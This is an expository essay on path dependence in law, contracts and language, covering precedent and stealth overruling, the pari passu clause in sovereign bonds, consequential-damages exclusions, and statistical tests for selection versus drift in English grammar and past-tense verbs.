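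Levi chose these cases knowing the outcome, which makes the doctrine's development look smoother than it was. The courts ruled for the makers in the saw wheel and boiler cases, and a judge in 1875 could reasonably have expected the exception to stay small. Circumstances had also changed by 1916, as makers increasingly sold through dealers. Cardozo pointed out that under the privity rule Buick owed a duty only to the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, argues that New York's intermediate appeal court slowed Cardozo's reform after the 1916 decision.

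### Three ways in which past cases constrain later ones

Precedent creates path dependence almost by definition. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* distinguishes three forms of it. One is increasing returns, in which each decision raises the chance that the next will take the same form. After *Devlin*, an injured person's lawyer had a reason to argue that the product resembled a scaffold, and each success gave the next lawyer another case to cite.

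Hathaway borrows the idea of evolutionary path dependence from biology. Long periods of little change alternate with bursts of rapid change, and even the bursts have to build on what already exists. Cardozo, for example, abandoned the old meaning of "dangerous" but kept the word and cited the poison case as his authority.

The idea of sequencing path dependence comes from the study of voting, where the order in which a group considers its options can determine which one it picks. Courts don't choose the order in which disputes arrive. If the scaffold had collapsed in 1860, the court might have found the saw wheel dangerous too, although nobody can test this.

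The precedents bound New York's judges to their predecessors' words but still allowed the law to change a great deal. One reason is that a large departure from precedent is harder to justify than a small one, so a judge who wants a different rule does better to make a small change and cite a similar case. Hathaway concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where path dependence is especially harmful.

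### Slippery slopes

People who oppose a small change often say that it will lead to a larger one. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) identifies many separate ways that one decision could make another more likely. A new law may persuade people that what it permits is right, for example, but other mechanisms work even if nobody changes their mind.

In one of Volokh's examples, marijuana is legal at first, and voters can keep it legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with harsh enforcement. Suppose 40 voters in 100 most want to keep it legal but would rather see a ban enforced harshly than flouted. Another 30 like the light ban best and the harsh one least. The last 30 like the harsh ban best and the light one second.

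The light ban beats legality by 60 votes to 40. A second vote, on stricter enforcement, passes by 70 to 30 because those who opposed any ban now join those who wanted a harsh one. Yet 70 of the 100 voters prefer legality to the harsh ban, and would have rejected it if someone had proposed it in one step. This is a sequencing effect in Hathaway's sense. It also makes the slippery slope argument sensible for the 30 who like the light ban best, who should oppose it in the first vote if they can foresee the second.

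Small change tolerance, another of Volokh's mechanisms, depends on people reacting less to several small steps than to one large step of the same total size. Volokh gives two reasons for this, apathy and deference. Voters have little time, and learning about a minor bill may take more effort than influencing it would be worth, so he calls some of this apathy rational. Voters may also defer to legislators or experts on a minor question when they would insist on judging a major one themselves. If every step is minor, they keep deferring and never judge the change for themselves.

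Objecting to a small step can also damage a person's reputation. Volokh imagines a voter who cares little about a ban on .50-calibre rifles but whose neighbour chooses candidates based on it. The voter will find the neighbour a bit extreme unless the voter expects the ban to lead to broader ones. People who don't want to look extreme or petty may therefore keep quiet, even if they worry about where the steps will lead.

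Judges can tolerate small changes too, because legal rules are often vague at the margins, as Volokh notes. He imagines an exception to free speech that allows the state to punish racial, sexual and religious epithets. Suppose a trial judge applies it to an insult about someone's nationality. The appeal judges might have drawn the line elsewhere, but they think the case is close and let the ruling stand. The next judge starts from the extended exception and faces new close cases. Each ruling may be a reasonable reading of the one before, although the judges who created the exception would have rejected the last one.

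The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer questioned slippery slope arguments in *Slippery Slopes* (1985). He noted that anyone who makes one concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that the present step is acceptable. They are objecting to a later decision, so they need evidence that future decision-makers will fail to see a distinction that people can see now. Vague wording alone isn't enough evidence, since courts can often draw a sharper line. Schauer also thought that the other side could nearly always describe a slope running in the opposite direction.

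Rizzo and Whitman (2003) write in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that, in practice, people usually use slippery slope arguments to oppose a change in the status quo. But one of Volokh's examples supports Schauer's point about direction, because a middle position on obscenity could have moved towards more freedom as easily as towards less. Courts found the test for obscenity so hard to administer that, as Volokh recounts, the Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech.

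Schauer's demand for evidence is fair. Volokh's examples show that small steps can lead to an outcome most people would have rejected, but a list of mechanisms can't show how often this happens.

### Stealth overruling

The judges in Levi's chain may have believed that they were only applying an old principle to new products. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, studied stealth overruling, a practice he considers less innocent. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic round-up*, he defines it as changing the law without explicitly overruling the precedent. In an interview quoted in *More on Stealth Overruling* (Blackman, 2011), he said its hallmark is that the justices "are perfectly aware that they are overruling" and hide it.

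Friedman's main case is *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966). The US Supreme Court held that police must tell suspects in custody of their rights to silence and to a lawyer before questioning them, and that prosecutors generally can't use statements taken without the warnings. In 1971 the Court let prosecutors use such statements to contradict a defendant who testifies. In 1984 it excused officers who skip the warnings because of an urgent threat to public safety, and in 2004 it admitted physical evidence that police had found through an unwarned statement. *The Rise, Decline and Fall (?) of Miranda* (Kamisar, 2012) gives *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010) as a good example of the weakening of *Miranda*. The ruling allows police to obtain a waiver of the suspect's rights after questioning has begun.

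The justices had a chance to overrule *Miranda* openly in 2000 and declined by seven votes to two. Friedman argues that stealth lets them avoid the bad publicity an open reversal would bring. *Is Roe the New Miranda?* reports that between 70 and 94 per cent of Americans support *Miranda*, which would have given the justices reason to expect such publicity. The paper adds that most people probably know little about the exceptions. Hearing an actor recite the warnings on television gives viewers no reason to think the warnings protect suspects less than they did in 1966.

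Friedman's criterion is hard to apply because it depends on what the justices privately knew. A justice who thinks *Miranda* was a mistake might sincerely believe that each exception fits its purpose. The practice can also serve ends that most people now approve of. In the online law journal Jotwell, a review of Friedman's article points out that the Court spent decades undermining *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation. In 1950 it ordered the University of Texas to admit a Black student to its law school because the separate law school for Black students was not equal, but it did not overrule *Plessy*. It openly broke with *Plessy* four years later in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

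### Whether the law improves as it moves

Many economists and lawyers once thought that this process tended to improve the law. In 1973 Richard Posner, later a federal judge, argued that judge-made law tends towards efficient rules, roughly the terms people would have agreed on if bargaining cost nothing. Sokol (2019), in *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law*, traces how Paul Rubin and George Priest extended the idea to judges who don't care about efficiency. They argued that inefficient rules cause more waste, so people have more reason to challenge them in court.

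Suppose there are two rules, one efficient and one not, and judges decide every challenge by tossing a coin. Litigants challenge the inefficient rule in four years out of ten and the efficient one in one year out of ten. The inefficient rule then has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced each year, and the efficient one a 5 per cent chance. In the long run the efficient rule will be in force 80 per cent of the time, even though judges do not favour it.

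However, judges usually have policy preferences. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models judges who can distinguish precedents to suit those preferences, although doing so takes effort. For example, one judge might make dog owners liable whenever the dog is known to be dangerous. A later judge who sympathises with owners might then excuse them if the victim provoked the dog. The later judge's motive is partisan, but provocation is relevant, and the law now takes account of it. If judges have varied sympathies, their biases tend to cancel out over many cases, while the added detail remains. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this result the Cardozo theorem.

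The benefit depends on judges distinguishing precedents, because a judge who overrules one discards whatever the old rule had captured. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's companion model, where judges overrule instead, the rules are unstable and rarely converge to efficiency.

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), two of whom had helped to build the optimistic theories, tested convergence on real cases. They read 461 decisions by US state appeal courts between 1970 and 2005 in construction disputes involving the economic loss rule. Under that rule, a homeowner whose badly installed windows let in rain can't sue the builder for negligence to recover the cost of refitting them, because the loss is purely financial. The owner has to rely on a contract. If the rain also ruins the furniture, the owner can sue for negligence.

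Most states recognise some exceptions, such as fraud. If the law were converging, courts should increasingly have applied either the rule alone or the rule with those standard exceptions. They did so for about twenty years. The use of exceptions fell until the early 1990s, then rose. Niblett and colleagues call an exception idiosyncratic if courts elsewhere had rejected it on similar facts. These exceptions fell to about 10 per cent of cases by the mid-1990s, then also became more common. Niblett and colleagues remark that they would have reported convergence if they had written ten years earlier.

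The late rise in idiosyncratic exceptions rests on few cases. Courts applied them only 57 times in the whole period, and the upward trend after 1995 is just short of statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. It becomes significant when the count includes another 61 cases in which judges accepted such an exception in principle but found that it didn't fit the facts.

The differences between states are easier to see. New York's courts applied an exception in 16 per cent of cases and California's in 53 per cent. The share was falling in California and rising in Florida. Regional economies, the way states choose judges and the judges' politics did not explain the variation. Courts with more experience of the rule used idiosyncratic exceptions less often, so some of the disagreement may fade as cases accumulate. But the disagreement has continued. SCOTXblog's *The economic loss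 rule in Texas is more restrictive than the Restatement* describes a 2014 decision in which the Texas Supreme Court refused to let a general contractor recover purely financial losses from the owner's architect. Niblett and colleagues had counted that kind of claim among the standard exceptions.

This evidence counts more against Posner's original thesis than against the Cardozo theorem, which concerns average improvement and doesn't require states to agree. The idiosyncratic exceptions that spread after 1995 were mostly old ones that other courts had already considered and refused, so they added little new information. This weakens a possible defense, that the exceptions were refinements suited to facts the researchers didn't record.

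Zywicki, in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, assumes that the law was once efficient and asks what changed. He measures the demand for a favourable rule by multiplying its annual value by the number of years it should last. A rule worth $1 million a year is worth up to $20 million to an industry if it will last twenty years, but only $1 million if judges may drop it after one. Stricter adherence to precedent therefore gives interest groups more reason to spend money on shaping the law. Sokol doubts that the law ever had a general tendency towards efficiency, but makes an exception for antitrust law, where judges share a single goal and one court has the final word.

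### How outsiders can see the change

Niblett and colleagues could trace 35 years of change because appeal courts publish their reasons. Few other slow processes leave such records. Lawyers who copy a contract clause, for instance, rarely write down why they kept it. But published reasons may not be a judge's real reasons. In 1986 the US Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule in a shipping case that did not bind state courts. Later state decisions that cited the case rejected the plaintiff's claim 76 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those that did not. Niblett and colleagues caution that some judges may have cited it only to lend prestige to a conclusion they had already reached.

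Precedent can also lead judges to explain less. In *The Path Dependence of the Law*, Gillette (2000) suggests that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, and so may miss that conditions have changed. If so, the written record will contain the least explanation for steps that seem too small to need an argument.

Dissenting judges have a reason to describe a change in doctrine as larger than the majority admits, as Bartlett did in *MacPherson*. In the construction cases, at least one judge dissented in 9 per cent of the decisions applying a standard exception and in 19 per cent of those applying an idiosyncratic one. A researcher could use dissents as a rough signal of unsettled law, although about four in five of the idiosyncratic rulings drew no dissent.

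Doctrinal change is easiest to see when a court openly overrules a precedent. On 23 June 2022 the US Supreme Court held that suspects can't use the main federal civil rights statute to sue officers who fail to give *Miranda* warnings. It left *Miranda* in place, and few people outside the legal profession noticed. The next day it overruled *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a right to abortion since 1973. Protests began within hours, and in August Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Abortion would have drawn more attention than police procedure anyway, so the wording of the rulings explains only part of the difference in public reaction.

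## How copied contract clauses lose their meaning

Lawyers who copy a clause from an earlier contract can't always say what it is for, but they have good reasons to copy it. In 1997 the law professors Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner argued that a familiar clause can be worth more to its users than a better but unfamiliar one. Learning benefits come from past use, because courts have interpreted the clause and lawyers know what problems it causes. Network benefits come from other people using the same clause now and in the future. Investors can compare bonds without studying every contract, and a court ruling on one contract clarifies the clause for everyone else who uses it. Standard clauses therefore have increasing returns, meaning they become more valuable as more people use them, and a lawyer who proposes new wording gives up both benefits.

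*Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) describes two processes that can erode the meaning of a copied clause. In rote usage, lawyers include a clause because it is on the checklist, and no court or industry body tests what it means. In encrustation, they add jargon to the clause. A lawyer might take the contract from the last deal and adjust a phrase. The client thinks the clause is routine and doesn't check it, and the next lawyer copies the adjusted version. After some decades, several versions are in circulation, and nobody has compared their merits.

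Choi and colleagues call this random mutation, which resembles neutral drift. The alternative is rational design, in which people choose different words because they want different results. New York courts generally presume rational design when both sides are experienced businesses with lawyers.

### The pari passu clause

*Pari passu* is Latin for "in equal step". When a company is liquidated, creditors who rank pari passu share the proceeds in proportion to what it owes them. *Interpreting Contracts Without Context* (Coyle and Weidemaier, 2017) points out that the phrase is much less clear in a government bond, because nobody can liquidate a country and no bankruptcy court exists for one. Yet nearly all government bonds issued under foreign law contain it.

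In the oldest version, the government promises that the bonds will rank equally with its other debts. Some lawyers later changed "equally" to "equally in right of payment". In a rare version, the government promises outright to pay its creditors equally and ratably, meaning in proportion to what each is owed. Other lawyers added an exception for mandatory law, which would let a government pass a law against paying particular creditors.

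After Argentina defaulted in 2001, most of its creditors exchanged their bonds for new ones worth much less. The hedge fund NML Capital refused. It could win a judgment, but collecting from a foreign state is very hard. NML therefore argued that the phrase "in right of payment" barred Argentina from paying the new bondholders unless it paid NML in proportion. Argentina replied that it had only promised not to pass a law lowering the bonds' rank.

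A federal court in New York sided with NML in December 2011 and later issued an order to enforce the ruling. If Argentina owed NML and other holdouts an overdue $1 billion, for example, the order barred it from paying a $50 million interest payment on the new bonds in full unless it also paid the whole $1 billion. The appeals court agreed with the ruling in 2012, and wrote a year later that "the particular language of the pari passu clause dictated a certain result". Argentina defaulted again in 2014 because the order stopped it from paying the new bondholders alone.

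If Choi and colleagues are right about how the wording arose, nobody had decided that Argentina's creditors should have this power. The French employers who converted a labour law knew what they wanted from it, and Cardozo knew he was widening a duty, but the lawyers who added "in right of payment" probably had no comparable aim. The words made no practical difference until NML relied on them.

Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024), in *Contractual Landmines*, describe such wording as lying dormant, sometimes for many years, until somebody uses it as leverage in a dispute. In a sample of current government bonds, they also found vague changes that looked deliberate and made it riskier to be a creditor, so chance copying doesn't account for every harmful change.

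### How slowly the bonds changed

To see how the market responded, Choi and colleagues collected 829 government bond offerings made between June 2011 and December 2016. They excluded bonds issued under a government's own law, which it can rewrite to defeat holdouts, leaving 691 foreign-law offerings from 90 governments. They compared each government's clauses with the version it used before June 2011. They separated changes to the core wording from explanations added alongside it, such as a warning to investors or a statement that the clause did not require proportional payment.

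| Version of the clause | Share of offerings, 2011 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds rank equally | 22.6% | 17.6% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally in right of payment | 30.2% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Government pays creditors equally and ratably | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Any of these, subject to mandatory law | 47.2% | 47.3% | 21.5% |

In 2013, after two courts had ruled against Argentina, the payment wording was slightly more common in new bonds than in 2011. The increase may only reflect which countries borrowed that year, but there was no sign that governments were abandoning the wording. Only four governments changed their core wording before October 2014. According to *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017), by the same three professors, governments issued trillions of dollars in bonds with an uncorrected clause before meaningful revisions began.

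Lawyers and officials gave Choi and colleagues several reasons for waiting. Nobody wanted to be the first to sell bonds with an unfamiliar clause, and many hoped a higher court would reverse the ruling. If governments changed the wording in new bonds, a court might also infer that the old wording, still in their outstanding bonds, had meant what NML claimed. The officials and bankers who arranged each sale would probably have changed jobs by the time a crisis came.

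The evidence fits the worry about old bonds. Before October 2014, governments that had issued no bonds between January 2006 and June 2011 used the payment wording in 13.5 per cent of their offerings, compared with 32.9 per cent for governments that had issued bonds in that period. From October 2014 on, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

An earlier case suggests that ignorance of the clause's purpose also slowed its revision. After a Belgian court accepted a similar argument against Peru in 2000, bond lawyers considered rewriting the pari passu clause or changing the voting rules so that a large majority of bondholders could bind the rest to a settlement. The voting rules were longer and more complicated, but lawyers understood them and coordinated a change in about two and a half years, while the pari passu clause stayed unchanged for more than a decade. Choi and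 colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect because the two clauses serve different purposes.

Redrafting sped up after three meetings of lawyers and officials in October 2014. Two of the three professors had organised one of the meetings, at Columbia Law School, to find out why the clauses hadn't changed. They concede that they may have accidentally helped to change the clauses.

### What the redrafting proves

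Governments with different versions of the clause moved towards the oldest one. Twelve even dropped the mandatory-law exception, which had given them the best protection against holdouts. This is the study's strongest evidence for random mutation. If governments had chosen their wording deliberately, those with the payment wording should have tried to restore whatever they had meant by it, and the others should have left theirs alone.

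The International Monetary Fund (IMF) complicates this account, because it was urging governments to adopt a standard clause and reporting on their progress. Choi and colleagues reply that 22 of the 24 governments that moved away from their old versions also took further steps against holdout creditors, which they treat as voluntary. But 21 of those 22 had added a statement that the clause didn't require proportional payment, an addition the IMF had endorsed in 2014.

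Choi and colleagues also report that governments settled on the narrowest description of the debts the clause covered. Lawyers had long understood that "external indebtedness" covers less than "obligations", which might include pensions. So some of the differences that disappeared had a known meaning, while others may have had none, and convergence alone isn't enough to tell which kind a difference was. People in the market told the researchers that the variations were largely meaningless, but they said so after a ruling most of them disliked.

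The clause's wording may not have been decisive. In December 2016 the same trial judge explained that he had granted the order partly because of Argentina's misconduct towards its creditors and the court, so he might not have granted it against a government with the same clause and a better record.

### How common such clauses are

Choi and colleagues use the term "contractual black hole" for a clause that has lost all recoverable meaning, and want courts to stop searching for what the parties intended by it. Bernstein (2017), in *Black Hole Apparitions*, accepts that these clauses exist, but objects that nobody has systematic evidence of how common they are and doubts that courts could recognise one reliably.

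A clause can look empty for other reasons. An industry that settles its disputes in private arbitration may have no published rulings on a clause that everyone in the industry understands. Businesses may leave a term vague because they would rather settle its meaning when a problem arises and they know the facts. They may also keep a clause they think is useless, because asking to delete it could suggest that they expect to sue. In the Argentina case, neither side argued that the clause meant nothing.

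Bernstein also thinks markets can learn to repair their contracts faster. The American textile industry took eighteen years to agree on its first standard trading rules, then revised them repeatedly with much less conflict. Silk traders needed seven years for their first rules, about a year for an amendment in 1921 and only months for another in 1924. These trades had associations whose committees were responsible for the text, so they are better evidence that such committees help than that markets can repair contracts without them. Bernstein adds that the Argentina ruling may do some good by making lawyers more careful about needless edits.

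Coyle and Weidemaier looked for similar trouble in ordinary business contracts, using a hand-coded sample of important contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2000 and 2012. Of the contracts with an arbitration clause, 22.8 per cent used wording that seemed to cover every dispute but left gaps. For example, some courts read a promise to arbitrate disputes "arising out of" a contract as covering only disputes about its interpretation or breach. Adding "or relating to" makes the clause cover far more.

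Among the arbitration clauses, 7.6 per cent expressly let the arbitrator decide whether a dispute belonged in arbitration. Most of the rest relied on an arbitration body's rules, and courts disagree about whether referring to those rules is enough to give the arbitrator that power.

Clauses that choose which state's law applies have the same weakness. If a contract states only that New York law governs its interpretation, a party accused of fraud can argue that another state's law governs the fraud claim, because fraud is not a question of interpretation. Coyle and Weidemaier list five such ways to avoid the chosen law, all of which a carefully written clause can prevent.

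Coyle and Weidemaier conclude that clauses with the troublesome features of a black hole are common, perhaps endemic. Their evidence shows that small differences in copied wording can decide a case even though neither side thought about them. It doesn't show that the clauses have lost their meaning, because everybody still knows what an arbitration clause is for. Coyle and Weidemaier think this distinction matters little, since a judge must choose between two readings either way. It matters more to anyone trying to prevent the problem, because a drafter can clarify a vague clause but can't tell how to fix one that has no known purpose.

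### A clause copied into the wrong contracts

A clause can also become harmful when lawyers copy it accurately into a different kind of deal. *Consequential Damages* (2024), by Chowdhury, Chudkowski and colleagues, examines clauses that limit which losses a party can recover after a breach of contract. A firm that sells cheap computer support has good reason to exclude liability for its customers' lost profits, since one fault could shut down a large business. But someone buying a company is usually paying for its future profits. If the seller has misdescribed the company, the same exclusion could leave the buyer with almost nothing to claim.

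Glenn West, a retired takeover lawyer, suspects that these exclusions spread from construction and supply contracts. He and Sara Duran warned colleagues about them in 2008. He warned them again in 2015, when other prominent lawyers began to repeat the warning at conferences and in mock negotiations.

Chowdhury and colleagues sampled 1,050 contracts from 2010 to mid-2023. In acquisitions of private companies, the exclusions most harmful to buyers averaged 0.84 per clause up to 2015 and 0.45 afterwards. In other commercial agreements, the average stayed at 1.1. This comparison can't prove that the campaign caused the improvement, because many of the same exclusions make sense in ordinary commercial agreements, so lawyers had less reason to remove them there. But more than 85 interviews support the link. Several senior lawyers said they had used West's articles to persuade the other side, and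 an opposing negotiator once sent Duran her own article.

One judge interviewed, a former takeover lawyer, explained the copying by saying that no client will pay a lawyer to think through every clause, "so, you do path dependence". The lawyer checks that the wording is close to what others use and hopes the clause never matters.

In his response to the study, West agrees that lawyers copy too much but rejects the idea that a clause must be either intelligently designed or gibberish. Lawyers rarely get a chance to rewrite a standard clause, so they patch it. The study opens with a long, almost unreadable clause that Chowdhury and colleagues had taken for gibberish. West pointed out that the clause, which came from a 2012 deal, left out several of the most harmful exclusions and let the buyer recover some foreseeable profits. Chowdhury and colleagues now accept that it mostly works. Anyone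 who classifies contract wording from the outside could make the same mistake, because careful repairs can look like accidental clutter.

West also read 58 acquisition agreements from early 2024. Many excluded only punitive damages, which courts rarely award for breach of contract, but a few still had the old broad list. In the larger study, about half of the acquisition contracts at the end of the period contained at least one of the most harmful exclusions. One lawyer, asked why even his own firm's deals still included such clauses, described sitting with a client at two in the morning, with one negotiating session left, and deciding the clause wasn't worth raising.

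## How languages change, and how chance is told apart from preference

Speakers copy one another much as bond lawyers copy old contracts, and in English no committee approves the result. Researchers can now see a language change afterwards by counting how often writers used each form in each period, using large collections of dated texts called corpora. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield held that nobody can ever see a language change, as his fellow linguist Robin Clark recalled in Penn Today. Counting doesn't show why a form spread, which can happen because people prefer it or because of chance in copying.

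### The rise of "do"

Speakers of Middle English asked questions by putting the verb before the subject, and negated sentences by putting "not" after the verb. *Reflexes of Grammar in Patterns of Language Change* (Kroch 1989) quotes a writer who asks what tribulations "suffered the Holy Appostyls", where a modern writer would ask what tribulations "did the holy apostles suffer". In the fourteenth century some writers began to add "do", as in "Where doth the grene knyght holde hym?" By 1700 this pattern had largely replaced the old one.

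"Do" also spread in plain statements, such as "I doe heare a good manerly Begger at the doore", until the middle of the sixteenth century. It then declined, and today it survives in them mainly for emphasis. Someone studying the trend in 1550 could reasonably have expected "do" to end up in every kind of sentence.

Kroch links the change to the loss of a rule that had let ordinary verbs move to the position of an auxiliary verb such as "will". Once "perceive" could no longer move in front of "not", writers needed another word there to carry the tense.

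If a researcher plots the share of such sentences that contain "do", the line climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Linguists have found this S-shape in many changes. Kroch describes it with the logistic equation:

p = e^(k + st) / (1 + e^(k + st))

Here p is the new form's share, t is time, s is the speed of the change, and k sets how far the change had gone at time zero. The equation is easier to read as ln(p / (1 − p)) = k + st. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of the new form against the old one, so these odds grow by the same factor in every period.

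Suppose a new form starts with 1 per cent of uses and its odds triple every fifty years. Its share at fifty-year intervals is then 1, 3, 8, 21, 45, 71, 88 and 96 per cent. The form gains 2 percentage points in the first interval, 26 in the fifth and 8 in the seventh, although its odds grow at the same rate throughout. The gains are small at first because there are few examples of the new form to copy, and they shrink again once few uses of the old form are left to replace.

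Kroch argues that "do" spread at the same rate, s, in every kind of sentence that the lost rule affected. It was more common in some kinds than in others, so k differed between them. This contradicted C.-J. Bailey's earlier assumption that a form spreads fastest where it is already most common.

### What chance alone can do

Suppose people use the past tense of "sneak" N times in each generation, and choose "sneaked" or "snuck" each time by copying a random use from the generation before. Nobody prefers either form, so any change in their shares is neutral drift. Biologists call this copying process the Wright–Fisher model. If each form has half the uses, its share in the next generation will typically differ from half by the square root of 0.25/N, which is 5 percentage points if N is 100 and 0.5 points if N is 10,000.

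These small movements add up, because each generation copies the latest shares and nothing pulls them back to half. After 25 generations, a form's share is typically about 24 percentage points from where it started if N, the number of copies per generation, is 100, and about 2.5 points if N is 10,000. When N is 100, one of the two forms disappears after about 140 generations on average. Unlike the shares in a Pólya urn, these shares never settle at a mixture, because each generation replaces the last.

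*Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) explains that N reflects how often people use a word and how long they remember what they heard, as well as the number of speakers.

Chance can even produce an S-curve, which many linguists had accepted as a sign that speakers preferred the winning form. In *Evolutionary forces in language change*, Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016) simulated copying without any preference, then grouped the jagged results into a few long periods, as linguists usually do with old texts. In their example, the grouped points formed a smooth S. One example can't show how often this happens, but it means the shape alone isn't proof of selection.

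### A test borrowed from genetics

Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, looked for selection with the frequency increment test, which geneticists had developed for tracking variants of genes. The test first divides each change in a form's share by a measure of how much change chance would produce:

Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2 × v₁ × (1 − v₁) × (t₂ − t₁))

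In this formula, v₁ and v₂ are the form's shares at two successive times, t₁ and t₂. Chance moves a share most when it is near half and when a long time has passed, so the same change then gives a smaller Y. For example, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent over ten years gives a Y of 0.045, while a rise from 5 to 15 per cent over ten years gives 0.103.

The second step is to test whether the average Y differs from zero by more than the scatter of the values can explain. Suppose one form has rescaled changes of 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.02, and another has 0.20, −0.10, 0.15, −0.12 and 0.07. Both average 0.04. Chance would produce an average at least that far from zero about once in 200 times for the first form, but more than half the time for the second. These probabilities are p-values, and researchers usually reject chance as the explanation when the p-value is below 0.05. They don't need to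 know N for this test, because they can estimate the strength of the random element from the scatter.

Newberry and colleagues applied the test to three changes in English. For past-tense verbs, they used the Corpus of Historical American English, which has more than 400 million words from 1810 to 2009. They found 36 verbs with two competing past tenses, which appeared 704,081 times in all. For "do", they took 20,729 sentences from about seven million words of British English. They also studied 5,475 negative statements from the twelfth to the sixteenth centuries, when "Ic ne secge" became "I ne seye not" and then "I say not".

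| Change | p-value |
|---|---|
| Past tense of 36 verbs (e.g. lighted → lit) | Below 0.05 for six verbs |
| "Do" in negative statements (they say not → they don't say) | 0.005 |
| "Do" in negative commands (say not that → don't say that) | 0.003 |
| "Do" in affirmative questions (say they? → do they say?) | 0.18 |
| "Do" in negative questions (say they not? → don't they say?) | 0.27 |
| Forms with "not" replace "ne" alone | 0.02 |
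| "Not" alone replaces forms with "ne" | 0.04 |

There is fairly good evidence of selection in changes to negation. An old explanation is that speakers add a word for emphasis, as with "not at all" today, and the word loses its force once everybody uses it.

Six of the 36 verbs met the 5 per cent threshold for detecting selection. Four moved towards the irregular form (lit, woke, snuck and dove) and two towards the regular one (weaved and smelled). About two verbs would be expected to meet that threshold even if every change were due to chance, and Newberry and colleagues estimate that 30 per cent of the six are false alarms. But low p-values were too common across the whole set for chance to explain every verb, so selection probably affected some of them.

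The paper suggests that rhyme explains some of the moves towards irregular forms. "Dove" gained on "dived" while "drove" was becoming more common, after the invention of the car. "Quit" gained on "quitted" while "split" was becoming more common, partly because it had acquired the sense of leaving. In all eleven verbs whose irregular rhymes were becoming more common, the estimate favoured the irregular form. But only two of the eleven passed the test individually, and several, such as "know" and "tell", were already almost always irregular.

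Newberry and colleagues also propose that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then preferred it in negatives for consistency. This would be path dependence, and it conflicts with Kroch's claim of a single rate. But a p-value of 0.18 shows only that chance could have produced the rise in questions, and speakers may have preferred "do" there too.

### How grouping the years changes the answer

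A corpus contains dated texts but no generations, so a researcher has to decide which years to count together. For each verb, Newberry and colleagues grouped the years so that each group held roughly the same number of uses, with more groups for frequent verbs. "Light", with 8,869 uses, had ten groups, the first covering 1810 to 1863 and the last 1994 to 2009.

In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the verb analysis with thirteen different groupings of the data into time periods. Most groupings flagged between three and seven of the 36 verbs, so the general finding held up, but the set of flagged verbs was less stable. "Light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" were flagged under most groupings, although "sneak" was flagged under almost all of those with variable-length periods and none with fixed-length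 periods. "Awake" was flagged under only one.

Grouping years into long periods can also hide a rapid change. Newberry and colleagues had said that chance could explain the history of "burnt" and "burned". In their first period, which was long, "burned" had 86 per cent of uses. When Karjus and colleagues counted by decade, its share rose from 36 to 62 to 82 per cent over the first three decades, which looks much more like selection.

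Some of the problems come from the test itself. It assumes that the rescaled changes follow a bell curve, and only 63 per cent of the reanalysed series came close enough. Long, steady rises often don't meet this condition, so the test can be unreliable where a preference seems most obvious. It can also miss a preference that reverses. If speakers favour one form for a century and its rival for the next, the two movements cancel and the result looks like chance.

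The counts can also mislead. The last four uses of "telled" in the corpus span about a century, and all are in fiction, apparently to give a character a certain way of speaking. Many later examples of "spilt" are adjectives, often in "crying over spilt milk", not past-tense verbs.

### Measuring the strength of a preference

*Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* (Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) avoided the bell-curve assumption by training a neural network on artificial histories, some with selection and some without. The network's classifications were more consistent across groupings, but they only indicate whether a change involved selection.

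The method that Guerrero Montero and colleagues published in 2023 also estimates how strong the preference is. It finds the values of N and s that make the recorded history most likely, where s is the strength of selection. As in the logistic equation, the odds of a form change by a factor of e^s per unit of time. The method then finds the best fit with s fixed at zero and simulates 1,000 histories without selection to see how often chance produces as large a gap between the two fits. In the table below, a positive s favours the irregular form and a negative s favours the regular one. The p-values are in brackets.

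| Change | 10-year groups | 20-year groups | 40-year groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| quitted → quit | 0.022 (<0.001) | 0.025 (<0.001) | 0.026 (<0.001) |
| lighted → lit | 0.021 (0.03) | 0.022 (0.006) | 0.019 (0.03) |
| sneaked → snuck | 0.023 (0.068) | 0.024 (0.02) | 0.014 (0.24) |
| dived → dove | 0.0092 (0.43) | 0.0095 (0.24) | 0.0072 (0.49) |
| smelt → smelled | −0.036 (0.004) | −0.036 (<0.001) | −0.034 (<0.001) |
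| burnt → burned | −0.050 (<0.001) | −0.042 (<0.001) | −0.017 (0.014) |

The unit of time appears to be a year, since grouping the data into longer periods doesn't make the estimates larger. With an s of 0.025, the odds of "quit" rise by about 2.5 per cent a year and double roughly every 28 years. Speakers wouldn't notice a preference this slight, but over two centuries it would take a form from 8 per cent of uses to about 93 per cent.

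Of the six verbs that Newberry and colleagues had flagged, only "light", "wake" and "smell" also pass this test under all three groupings. The new method gives consistent evidence of selection in ten verbs, including "burn" and "spill", which chance had seemed enough to explain. For most of the 36 verbs, it still can't rule out chance.

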